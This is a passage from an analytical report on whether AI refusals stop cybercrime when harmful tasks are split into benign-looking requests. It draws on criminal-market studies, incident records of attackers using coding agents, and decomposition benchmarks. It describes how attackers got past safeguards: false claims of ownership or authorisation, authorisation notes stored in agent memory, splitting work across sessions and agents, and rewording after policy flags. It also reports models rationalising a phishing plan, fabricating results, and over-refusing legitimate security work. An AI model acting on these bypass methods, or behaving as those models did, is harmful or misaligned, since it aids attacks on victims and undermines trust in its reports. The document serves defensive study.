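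Other components are dual-use. Pay-per-install is one, since reputable companies also pay to have their software distributed. Caballero and colleagues studied only services that installed programs without the computer owner's informed consent, so they did not have to decide what counts as malware. A large grey area lies between those services and honest distribution. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* (2016) covers four of the largest commercial networks, whose customers paid $0.10 to $1.50 per installation, mostly to spread programs that inject advertisements, change browser settings or claim to clean up a computer. The researchers estimated that such networks drove over 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malware did. Proxies, which relay internet traffic and hide its origin, are also dual-use, as are remote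 administration tools, which differ from trojans mainly in having the owner's consent.

The remaining components have hardly any legitimate buyers. They include ransomware, stolen card details, access to hacked computers and the rental of servers that attack their visitors. Thomas and colleagues write that support centres in general have "no credible non-criminal applications", but this is too broad, because their own catalogue includes freelance writing, web hosting and the anonymity network Tor. Exploits are a partial exception, since van Wegberg and colleagues note that rare and valuable ones also sell through legal markets.

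A filter that sees only one part can work well on openly criminal parts, because a request for ransomware reveals its purpose. A request for an ordinary part gives the filter no sign of harm, and judging a dual-use part requires outside evidence. Blocking one necessary component is enough to stop a task, so refusing openly criminal parts would be a strong defence if every harmful project needed one and nobody else supplied it. But vendors in these markets specialise in such parts, so a person whom a model refuses can try to buy the part instead. The buyer has to spend some money, risks being defrauded, and may be exposed to police who watch the market. Refusal then hinders the project without necessarily stopping it, and Clymer and colleagues calculate its effect in much this way.

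Many of these parts also aren't software. A coding agent can't produce a valid stolen card number or a money launderer's bank account. An AI provider would see few coding requests to refuse for the goods that earned most of the revenue on anonymous markets. A shortage of those goods would limit a criminal no matter how well the model wrote code.

### Shared suppliers and replacement costs

If an innocent-looking part is too common to block, defenders might do better to look for a supplier that many criminals share. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist who studied spam, said in USENIX's *Interview with Stefan Savage* that a history of the drug war gave him this idea. Attempts to reduce the drug supply had failed partly because officials misunderstood the economics of distribution, and he thought computer security researchers had a similar gap in their knowledge.

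In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis, Savage and colleagues (2011) looked for such suppliers in the spam business. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010 and traced who had registered and hosted the sites. They also made more than 100 purchases of medicines, replica goods and software to learn which banks handled the payments. They proposed judging an intervention by its cost to the defender and its cost to the criminals, who must replace the lost resource and lose revenue in the meantime.

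The evidence suggests that a resource is a bottleneck when it has few suppliers and is slow or expensive to replace. A single registrar accounted for almost 40% of the domains that the spam advertised, but a new domain could cost less than a dollar, and spammers had shown that they could move quickly. Payments were even more concentrated, with three banks serving over 95% of the advertised goods, and a bank was much harder to replace. Opening a merchant account directly took days or weeks, and the researchers found no middleman who would provide one in under five days. When they kept buying for another four months, they found that many of the sellers had changed banks, but only one of the banks was one they hadn't seen before.

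Later events supported the argument about banks. Thomas and colleagues report that persistent complaints by brand owners in 2011 and 2012 disrupted criminals' payment processing for months at a time, and that a bank could seize over $1 million from a merchant. Actions against more easily replaced resources had shorter-lived effects. The botnet MegaD was back within a month of its takedown. Twitter disabled several million fake accounts but did not change how accounts were registered, and merchants were selling them again within two weeks.

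One hosting case complicates the contrast. When other networks disconnected the hosting company McColo in 2008, spam fell by more than 35%, and the spammers took about five months to move elsewhere, roughly as long as some of the payment disruptions lasted. McColo had hosted the control servers of several of the largest botnets, so it may have been a temporary bottleneck even though hosting in general was easy to find. The targets weren't chosen at random and the outcomes were measured in different units, so these cases can't show how much better one kind of disruption works than another.

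Removing a leading supplier doesn't always create a lasting shortage. After Russian police arrested Blackhole's alleged author in 2013, other exploit kits took its place. Van Wegberg and colleagues found that even when police closed whole markets, the effects on overall trade were only modest because buyers and sellers moved to the next market.

The recent takedowns also look temporary, at least for infostealers. In May 2025, Microsoft announced that it and its partners had seized or blocked about 2,300 domains behind Lumma, an infostealer that its developers rented to other criminals. In July, the security company Trend Micro reported that Lumma's activity had returned to near its usual level. StealC followed a similar course. It was targeted in June 2026, along with SocGholish and Amadey. *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes all three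 as malware-as-a-service platforms. In an announcement that appeared in Albanian Daily News' *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks* (2026), Europol called such tools the "assembly lines" of cybercrime and reported action against 326 servers and 142 domains.

Less than five months later, StealC was a target again. Zorz (2026), in *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins*, puts the total for the November action at 235 servers, and the Dutch police also report 218 domains. Either part of StealC had survived the June action or its operators had rebuilt it. It is too early to tell how long the effects of the November action will last.

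Lumma and StealC were shared suppliers with many customers, yet both recovered or survived. This counts against the simplest version of the bottleneck argument but fits Levchenko and colleagues' version fairly well, because investigators had mostly removed servers and domains, which are cheap to replace, and the software could go on running elsewhere.

Payment may no longer be the obvious bottleneck. Spammers needed card payments because their customers were ordinary shoppers. Ransomware gangs usually demand cryptocurrency, and Thomas and colleagues point out that Bitcoin has no central payment processor, so the place to intervene is the exchanges that convert it into ordinary money. The June action restricted over €41 million in criminal cryptocurrency, which is a substantial loss, but restricting existing funds doesn't necessarily stop criminals from receiving new payments.

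An AI provider is a supplier that many people share. Whether losing access would stop a criminal depends on how many other suppliers there are and how quickly the criminal could switch. In the survey by Thomas and colleagues, Google accounts with a verified phone number sold for between 8 and 50 cents each. An AI account that anybody can open is therefore easy to replace, like a domain name. It would be harder to replace, like a merchant account at a bank, if the provider checked identities or if no other available model could do the work.

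### Limits of the comparison with AI

Criminal suppliers often know what they are selling. Blackhole's author must have known the purpose of a server that attacks its visitors, and a provider that installs programs without consent has already broken the law in many countries. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that someone could get the same parts from a supplier who would object to the purpose. Suppliers with honest customers, such as hosting companies, freelance writers and banks, provide better evidence. They served criminals in large numbers, and some stopped when a third party complained. Complaints to the banks came from brand owners who had bought the goods and traced the payments, so the evidence of wrongdoing came from the finished product.

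Buyers in a criminal market also have to trust the sellers. A pay-per-install client can't easily check that the provider installed only that client's program on a computer. On the anonymous markets, one listing titled "source" drew ten reviews, most of them bad. To limit fraud, forums appoint reviewers and sometimes interview new members, and anonymous markets hold payments in escrow until the buyer is satisfied. Campobasso, Rădulescu and Brons (2023) found that successful forum markets resemble one another more than unsuccessful ones do, which suggests that trade depends on particular features like these. These arrangements take time and money, and police can exploit them. Thomas and colleagues describe officers who posed as vetted members and even took over whole forums.

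A person who gets code from an AI agent needs little of this. The agent has no reason to cheat, and the user can run the code to find out whether it works. If distrust helped keep criminals from buying custom parts, as van Wegberg and colleagues' theory suggests, then coding agents remove an obstacle that the market studies assumed was there. Those studies may therefore understate how easily someone could assemble software from separate requests today.

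An AI provider can observe more of a project than a single supplier in a criminal market can, which favours defenders. A domain registrar in the handbag scheme knows nothing about the accounts or the shipping. Levchenko and colleagues needed spam from a dozen sources, a set of automated web browsers and a credit card to reconstruct how one business fitted together. An AI provider that supplies ten components to one user already has all ten requests. It loses that advantage if the user divides the work among several providers, or gets some of the parts from an open-weight model or a criminal vendor.

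## What records of attackers' AI use show

The market studies describe how criminals obtained software before coding agents existed. Newer evidence of what they ask AI models for comes from session logs that security researchers recovered from attackers' machines and from investigations that AI providers published of accounts they banned.

### Logs left on attackers' machines

A coding agent usually logs its sessions on the computer where it runs. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, collected such logs from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini, and published its findings in August 2026. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake. Some files contained more than any one AI provider could have observed, including finished tools, stolen data and work done with other models.

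Talos sorted the activity into three kinds. Some people had an agent write malicious software. Others used AI to run criminal operations, such as fraud, on a larger scale. Many more searched for vulnerabilities, often to earn bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws in their software. Some of them appeared to be honest researchers, but Talos couldn't always distinguish them from people who claimed to be researchers as a cover.

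Talos concluded that the models' safeguards gave little protection on any platform, although its researchers found no sophisticated tricks. One of the most common methods was to claim ownership of the target, which models often accepted without proof. Other attackers described the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, or stored a general claim of authorisation in the notes that an agent loads at the start of each session. Splitting risky work across sessions and files was also effective. Talos lists splitting as one of several methods and gives no counts of how often each was used, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* treats it as the main finding.

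The clearest example of splitting up a task was Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran break-ins over several months without human involvement. Its operators divided each campaign among more than a dozen agents with separate roles, and no agent had the whole objective. Talos reports a series of successful break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia. It found little or no sign that the models resisted, and attributes this to the division of the work. That is plausible, but nobody gave the same models the undivided task, and other people in the records Talos collected got comparable help just by claiming they had permission.

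One operator wanted software for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working. The operator claimed to be testing the protection of a home network, and after some questions about the target, the model wrote the tools. The operator seemed to understand little about programming and left all the development to the model. The operator later complained that bots weren't connecting properly and mentioned Android televisions. Talos believes the operator already controlled nearly 2,000 of them. The model then objected repeatedly, and the operator insisted that the devices were virtual machines, but the model had already delivered the basic functions.

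The model used the session's history in this case and eventually reached the right conclusion, but it did so late because the strongest evidence appeared only when the operator tried to use the finished software. A session-level monitor would also have been late unless it acted on weaker signs, such as the operator repeatedly referring to the supposed tests as attacks. The model's late resistance still had some value because the operator had to argue with it over every repair.

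In another case, the model identified a problem and then explained it away. The operator of a bulk email business asked whether it was legal to email millions of old addresses about their supposed accounts. The model replied that the plan was close to phishing. The operator then claimed that the recipients were former users of the business's own site. The model accepted this and invented an explanation for dataset names in the session that contradicted it. Talos looked up the site and found public complaints from 2009 to 2011 that it had sent invitations to its users' contacts, who had never signed up.

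Models did refuse in other sessions. Some required proof of authorisation before testing a company's systems. A model refused one Brazilian operator's requests to run an attack program against a live website and to build a page for collecting passwords, but in other conversations a short claim of ownership was enough to start an attack. A Spanish-speaking operator spent a long time trying to get a model to search for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram. When that failed, the operator switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work quickly, so the first model's misuse uplift for this task was probably small.

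### How skill limited the results

According to Talos, novices could build malicious projects that technically worked, but the projects had limited functions and the novices couldn't improve them. Skilled users got far more from the same models.

The bulk email operator, for example, knew a lot about email but much less about programming. The agent built and ran a large system, often from instructions of only a few words. But email authentication, which lets a provider verify where a message came from, failed throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began to limit the messages. The agent spent much of its time repairing its own earlier changes. The Brazilian operator had an agent try about 1.9 million passwords against a website, and none worked.

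A French-speaking operator had more success, using AI to turn published research on a software flaw into a system for collecting passwords and other secrets from vulnerable servers. Its target list contained 9,180 addresses, and Talos found output from 54 of them. Talos recovered the operator's instructions to the agent, along with the tools and their results, but no conversations. The files are good evidence of what the system did, but they can't show whether the model ever refused to help build it.

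Talos also describes someone who secretly mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, with up to 582 connected at once. This person used AI on their servers, but none of the recovered conversations links it to the mining software. Records can contain evidence of both an attacker's AI use and their success without one having caused the other.

These cases partly support the market studies' suggestion that a coding agent might help most with combining parts and doing custom work. The agents did both for people who apparently couldn't do either themselves. Those people still had trouble judging whether the results were any good, and refusing requests doesn't affect that limit.

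### Fourteen companies and vague requests

Many attackers don't need to divide their requests carefully. In June 2026, the research group Open Analysis published OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, which describes an attacker who broke into a server and ran Claude Code and Codex there to attack other organisations. The server's owner noticed, copied the attacker's working directory, and gave the copy to the researchers. It contained more than 1,000 agent sessions and evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies.

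Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who presented the work as authorised security testing and often asked for little more than a general result. The article quotes the researchers' conclusion that Claude supplied much of the structure and technical skill the attacker seemed to lack. Claude looked for exposed services, wrote the code to attack them and collected the data.

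Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one, most of them when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. The agents often recognised that this was unlikely to be part of a legitimate test. The attacker got past most of the violations by rewording the request. As with the denial-of-service operator, the most revealing requests came after the model had already given substantial help. The logs contain no evidence that the attacker made any money.

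There were only ten blocks in more than 1,000 sessions, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the harmful use the safeguards caught. Some sessions were harmless, including one in which the attacker asked for help with a résumé. The count may also omit times when a model refused in ordinary conversation without recording a violation. Both models were at least a generation old, and OALABS accepts that newer ones might have been less willing to help. Its researchers triggered several violations themselves while using Claude to build a tool for analysing the logs, which shows that the same safeguards can also hinder defenders.

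The attacker had also stolen the Claude installation from a software developer, whose sessions were still in its directories, and for a time both were using it. A provider reviewing the account would have seen the developer's website design work and the attacker's criminal work under one name, and banning the account would have cut off the developer too.

This case is strong evidence that attackers did not need to divide their work carefully into harmless-looking requests to get help from these models. It is much weaker evidence about how well monitors could detect such division, because the attacker made so little effort to hide. Anyone who read the sessions in order would have found break-ins followed by estimates of what the victims' data was worth.

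### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

A better-organised group divided its work more deliberately. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. They had built a framework that divided an attack into technical tasks and assigned these to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate in isolation. The framework kept track of the whole attack and combined the results from many sessions, which is the joining step that the argument from composition requires.

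The attackers also falsely claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic's full report calls this role-play the key to gaining Claude's cooperation. The shorter announcement mentions the division into small tasks before the false identity. Because the attackers used both methods together, the case can't show how far either would have got them alone.

Anthropic could observe the requests, Claude's actions and their timing. It estimated from the pace and volume of activity that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people approving the main decisions. It inferred with high confidence that the attackers were a group sponsored by the Chinese state, and it found some evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work.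 The attackers therefore had to check what it told them.

Anthropic writes that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Evidence from many requests therefore revealed an attack that had been missed when tasks were judged singly, though only after the campaign had begun. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations and the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began working on ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

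Outsiders have had little means of checking Anthropic's account. Check Point Research notes that independent researchers disputed it because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own systems. Anthropic also originally reported an attack speed of thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Neither point gives much reason to doubt that the campaign happened, but nearly everything known about it comes from Anthropic's reading of its own data.

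In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) later compared this group with other attackers whom Anthropic had banned. They counted the types of attack technique each attacker used and separately scored the attacker's risk from 0 to 100. The espionage group scored 100 but had used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers and fewer than several low-risk ones. A monitor that counted the kinds of help each user received would therefore not have singled out the most dangerous user. Guru and colleagues distinguish the group by how the framework linked the techniques together.

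### Building blocks obtained from ChatGPT

OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes the closest published match to the pattern in which a user collects components and assembles them elsewhere. According to the report, a Russian-speaking operator used several ChatGPT accounts to develop programs for remote access and password theft. The model refused direct requests for malicious software. The operator instead asked for code that performed individual functions, and returned to the same code in later conversations.

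OpenAI saw the requests and the code, and it found posts about the activity in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals, but it did not see the pieces being assembled. *Cyber Operation* (2025), a separate OpenAI publication on the same case, says only that the operator "likely assembled" the pieces into malicious workflows and that the company could not verify anything that happened outside its platform. OpenAI regards the pieces as harmless unless somebody misuses them. This seems generous for some of them, which were apparently meant to hide programs from security software. A stricter classifier might have blocked those without any information about the rest of the project.

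The same report describes a group of Korean-language accounts, many of them active in the same narrow periods. Each account seemed to concentrate on one technical task, which may have been meant to hide the project or may have reflected different employees' jobs. Either way, someone who reviewed a single account would have seen only one part of the work. OpenAI linked the accounts to one another and found similarities with a known campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions, but it did not attribute the accounts to a government.

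A third group wrote in Chinese and used ChatGPT for phishing messages and for debugging its tools. Its activity overlapped with that of groups that security companies had already described. At least one ChatGPT account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Finding that link required evidence from outside the conversations.

OpenAI disabled the accounts in all three cases and shared technical indicators with other companies. It reported no evidence that its models had given anyone a novel offensive capability. A model can still save a criminal weeks of work without providing one, and OpenAI did not measure how long the same work would have taken without ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the Chinese-language group mainly wanted to make its existing work more efficient.

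An earlier OpenAI report, *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025), from June, described another group of Russian-language accounts that the company banned for using ChatGPT to develop and debug Windows malware. People also use innocuous requests for crimes that involve no malware. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, includes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by non-native speakers. Such text can look as ordinary as Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email, and OpenAI says it looks for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of relying on isolated exchanges.

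### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an Iranian operator used free accounts in 16 single-user organisations to build phishing pages and surveillance software aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the operator broke the work into ordinary-looking web development requests and spread tasks over later, smaller sessions.

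This is probably the most direct field evidence that decomposition helps an attacker, but it is far from an experiment. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided requests. Those requests also came later and may have concerned easier or less suspicious parts of the work. The operator's finished program recorded keystrokes and took screenshots, which are harder to pass off as web development, so some of what the safeguards missed may have been recognisable as harmful without any knowledge of the earlier sessions. Anthropic observed the operator building and testing tools but not using them in live operations.

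Two other Iranian units got help in much the same way as OpenAI's Russian-speaking operator. Anthropic linked them with high confidence to paramilitary and domestic security agencies, and banned 16 accounts. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but the safeguards let through many requests for the software behind their surveillance. One result was a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and collected the identities of social media users. A classifier for harmful subject matter will detect it more easily in a request to profile a dissident than in a request to repair a database interface.

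Attackers have also split up work unrelated to malware. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed their full intent. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests, and the company discovered the group through an internal investigation. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why it had failed.

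Anthropic banned the accounts, but the Yemeni group had already built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude. In Mali, someone who appeared to be a consultant to the state intelligence service used Claude to design a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. That system runs on local computers with a local model, and Anthropic acknowledges that its ban did not affect the deployment. Closing an account stops further help but leaves the user with the code already written, so early detection matters more for software than for a service that the provider has to keep supplying.

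Several cases also show that one account does not always represent one person. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations with stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a customer's account. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters spent about three weeks using a key stolen from one victim while attacking others. In both cases, the misuse appeared under the names of the keys' owners. A team of Russian freelancers developing military drone software held nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary work. Most of a group's accounts can therefore look harmless when each is monitored separately.

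Anthropic reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against it. The safeguards may have worked, attackers may have chosen models that were easier to misuse, or some misuse may have gone undetected. The finding is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how well these newer safeguards stop a harmful task split into benign-looking requests.

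### Who is missing from the records

Anthropic says the cases in its September report are not typical, because it chose the most notable and novel ones. In most of the report's cyber operations, AI carried out or coordinated attacks directly. Guru and colleagues examined a broader set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Malware development appeared in 560 of them (67%), while only 54 (6.5%) used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Someone who read only the notable cases would underestimate how much misuse consists of requests for code, which is where decomposition is most relevant.

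Guru and colleagues selected the 832 accounts from a larger number of bans because there was enough detail to classify the techniques, so the sample isn't random either. The share of attackers they rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They don't report how many accounts Anthropic examined or how many people tried to misuse Claude, so the data can't show the rate of misuse or how often safeguards fail.

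Attempts that ended when a model refused are especially hard to find. Suppose 100 people ask a model for malicious software, and 80 give up when it refuses. The other 20 reword or divide their requests and get what they want. Investigators later catch five of the 20 and publish what they did. The published cases then include five in which refusal failed and none in which it worked, even though it stopped 80 of the 100 people. The real proportion could be much higher or lower, and it can't be worked out from the published cases.

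The 15 people who were never caught are also missing from these records, and they may have been the most careful. Talos found files that their owners had left exposed, and the attacker in the OALABS case kept full logs on someone else's server. A person who divided a task well enough to avoid every monitor and kept the files private would appear in neither kind of record. Some attackers also avoid the providers. Check Point Research found criminal forum users who recommended running open-weight models on their own machines to escape monitoring. The case evidence may therefore understate both how often refusal works and how often careful decomposition succeeds.

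The records cover few honest users to compare with the attackers. A provider may later find that a criminal asked for seven components over three weeks, but the published cases don't include the number of ordinary developers who asked for the same seven. Without that number, nobody can calculate the false-positive rate of a rule that would have caught the criminal.

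## Experiments comparing whole and divided requests

In the records of real misuse, attackers often divided their work and lied about its purpose at the same time, and nobody gave the same models the undivided task for comparison. Researchers make that comparison in experiments by asking a model for something openly harmful and for the same thing in parts. Six such studies from 2024 to 2026 all found that, on average, models refused less or helped more when the task was divided. The size of the effect varied between studies, and few of their tasks resemble writing malware.

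### How often models refuse openly harmful requests

Anthropic's system cards, which describe how it tested each new model, show mixed baseline results for recent models. On cyber-related tests in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. On safety tests for coding and computer use, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 between two older models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic acknowledges that the later Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although those tests cover much more than code. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions on its consumer site made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the programming interface without such instructions.

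A very high refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a system recognises harm. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions from ordinary benchmarks. A system this cautious would probably refuse many components of malware, whether an attacker or an honest developer asked for them.

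Kothamasu and colleagues report refusal rates for whole harmful tasks, including rates for fairly recent models. Six of their seven agents refused between 88% and 96% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5 refused the most. Most of the tasks involve misusing a company's systems, so these aren't refusal rates for malicious code. The rates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. GPT-5-mini refused 88% of these tasks, but only 46% of those in another benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, and 24% of those with a malicious user in a third, OpenAgentSafety. Kothamasu and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that their own tasks are more clearly harmful. Dividing such tasks can reduce refusals by more, because agents refuse more of them when they are whole.

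### Two models working together

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested whether a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that accepts them can achieve together what neither can alone. The study covers explicit images, hacking scripts, manipulative tweets and code with deliberate security flaws.

For the experiment on flawed code, Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 programming problems, each with three flaws that somebody might plant in the solution, for a total of 300 tasks. An attempt succeeded if the code solved the problem and contained the flaw, and GPT-4 judged both. Claude 3 Opus succeeded at none of the tasks by itself because it nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, succeeded at only 2%, mainly because it wasn't capable enough. Together, the two models succeeded at 43%. When Llama 2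 70B handled all the parts itself, it succeeded at only 3%, so the gain came from the stronger model's help and not merely from splitting up the work.

No other pair gained as much. With help from Opus, Mistral 7B rose from 24% to 50%, but Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25% to 31%. The two smaller Llama models started at zero and reached 10% and 4%. A strong model seems to have helped most when the weak model needed its help and was able to use it.

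The strong model never received the malicious part of the job in these combinations. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can contribute to harm without producing a malicious output.

Brown and colleagues object that strong models don't refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues provide for their hacking scripts. If a model will do a task when asked directly, an experiment using that task can't measure what an attacker gains by dividing the request. The objection is weaker for the experiment with planted flaws, where all three Claude models nearly always refused.

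Brown and colleagues designed their own test to avoid this problem. They generated thousands of multiple-choice questions and kept a question only if safety-trained models refused it, several strong models willing to answer it agreed on the answer, and weak models usually got it wrong. This left fifty biology questions. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. The researchers then had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, derive smaller questions from each original. They gave these to GPT-5, and Qwen used the replies to choose a final answer. This raised the share of correct answers to 50.6%. None of the four jailbreak methods they tried on GPT-5 exceeded 19%.

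For models that refused less, dividing the question had no such advantage over a jailbreak. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65% of the questions correctly when asked directly. Dividing the questions raised this to 82%, but all four jailbreaks did slightly better.

The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates GPT-5's contribution. Brown and colleagues count refusals as wrong answers, so GPT-5 scored far below chance. They define misuse uplift by comparing the attacker's result with that of the weak model working alone, and the weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored at about chance. If the questions have four options, as the published examples do, chance is 25% and the uplift is about 25 percentage points rather than 49.

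The uplift was smaller still for some attackers with a better open-weight model. Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the questions correctly both with and without GPT-5's help. Qwen2.5-72B gained 10 points. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37, but it had refused some of the direct questions, and people can remove such refusals from an open-weight model. Brown and colleagues spent less effort tuning these runs, so better preparation might have produced somewhat more uplift.

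GPT-5 answered only 48% of the smaller questions and refused many of them, probably because they didn't look innocent enough. In a separate test, dividing questions that the strong model was willing to answer lowered accuracy. Dividing a request therefore helps an attacker only if refusals would have reduced quality more than the division does.

### Agents that receive a task in parts

DecompBench, a benchmark that Kothamasu and colleagues built from hand-written templates, tests whether an agent would carry out a long task, which multiple-choice questions can't show. The agent works in a simulated company with databases, code repositories, cloud storage and a chat service. Each agent received 253 harmful tasks, first whole and then as a series of steps. The researchers cleared the conversation history after every step but kept the agent's changes to files and databases, so later steps could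 build on earlier ones.

A task counted as complete only if the agent passed every checkpoint. About three quarters of the checkpoints were automatic, such as a check for a particular row in a database. For the others, a language model judged the agent's actions or the quality of its output. A divided task counted as refused if the agent refused any step.

| Agent | Refused when whole | Refused when divided | Completed when whole | Completed when divided |
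|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

At six steps per task, even the strictest agent's 16.6% refusal rate would correspond to refusing only about 3% of steps if refusals were independent.

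Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol refused more divided tasks and completed fewer than the older closed models did. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the lower completion rates to overthinking. Refusals explain some of the difference, but not most of it for Anthropic's models, where Opus 5 completed 25 percentage points fewer divided tasks than Haiku 4.5 but refused only 8 points more. The researchers ran the larger models only once each, which is too little evidence to conclude that newer models resist decomposition better.

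Across the seven agents, between 68% and 97% of the failures on divided tasks were mistakes rather than refusals. Agents used services incorrectly, produced unconvincing forgeries or ran out of steps. An attacker who noticed such a mistake could often try again.

Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the whole tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B that does not refuse requests, and it completed none of them. They offer this as evidence that an attacker with only a weak model would fail, but Llama 3.1 8B is very small, and a person could download a much better model. GLM-5.3 is open-weight and completed more of the divided tasks than Opus 5 did, so the table gives little reason to think that access to Opus 5 would have helped someone with the hardware to run GLM-5.3.

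Dividing requests made less difference on tasks that models often accepted whole. GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 33% to 49% on MT-AgentRisk, but from 0% to 68% on DecompBench. The increase on DecompBench is larger partly because its tasks were chosen as ones that models refuse whole but accept in parts. Such tasks are suitable for testing whether decomposition can work, but they don't show how often it works on the tasks an attacker might want done.

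### Coding agents and ordinary engineering tickets

*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested coding agents with engineering tickets, the short written work orders that many software teams use. The attacker in its scenario is someone who can add tickets to a company's list, such as a malicious employee. Each of the 199 attacks consists of three tickets that look like routine work on a web application. The application is still secure after the first two and has an exploitable flaw after the third.

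This harm differs from malware because it leaves a flaw in the company's own software instead of giving the attacker a program. The flaw could later expose private data or give someone permissions they shouldn't have.

MOSAIC-Bench has the most convincing measure of success of the six studies. For every attack, Steinberg and Gal started the finished application and ran a program that tried to exploit the flaw. They checked 100 of the reported successes by hand and confirmed them all. Nine coding agents, working on each ticket in a new session, produced exploitable code in 53% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 86% (GPT 5.3) of the attacks. The agents refused only twice in nearly 1,800 attempts.

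Steinberg and Gal also asked four of the agents for the whole change in one request, and the share of exploitable results fell to between 0% and 20%. The two Claude models mostly refused, while the two OpenAI models mostly wrote a secure version of the code, a defence that a study counting only refusals would miss. Neither defence had much effect when the change was divided into several requests.

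Dividing the requests may not explain the whole contrast. Steinberg and Gal say they phrased the whole requests as ordinary tickets, but in one refusal they quote, Claude wrote that the request explicitly asked for a security vulnerability. The whole requests may therefore have revealed a harmful aim that the three tickets left out. The direct test also seems to have covered only some of the attacks, because the reported percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 199.

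Steinberg and Gal kept about half of some 400 candidate attacks, rejecting those that didn't work reliably or that divided the work unnaturally. They warn that the success rates don't apply to engineering tickets in general. Coding agents also write insecure code by accident, so some of these results may reflect ordinary coding errors more than a failure to recognise an attack.

A company can inspect the combined changes to its own code, but AI reviewers that read all the changes together still approved about a quarter of the exploitable ones on average. Access to the rest of the code reduced this to 16%. When five reviewers were told to examine the changes as a professional attacker would, they approved between 3% and 18%. One of them, the small open-weight model Gemma-4-E4B, caught 88% of the attacks and flagged 4.6% of 608 real code changes from GitHub. Steinberg and Gal had selected the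 attacks using reviewers without this instruction, so an attacker who expected it might do better.

### Hiding the purpose and separating the parts

Experiments that compare a whole harmful task with its parts usually change two things at once. The parts omit the harmful purpose, and the model receives them separately. The distinction between these changes matters for monitoring, because tracking a session can link the requests but can't recover a purpose that nobody stated.

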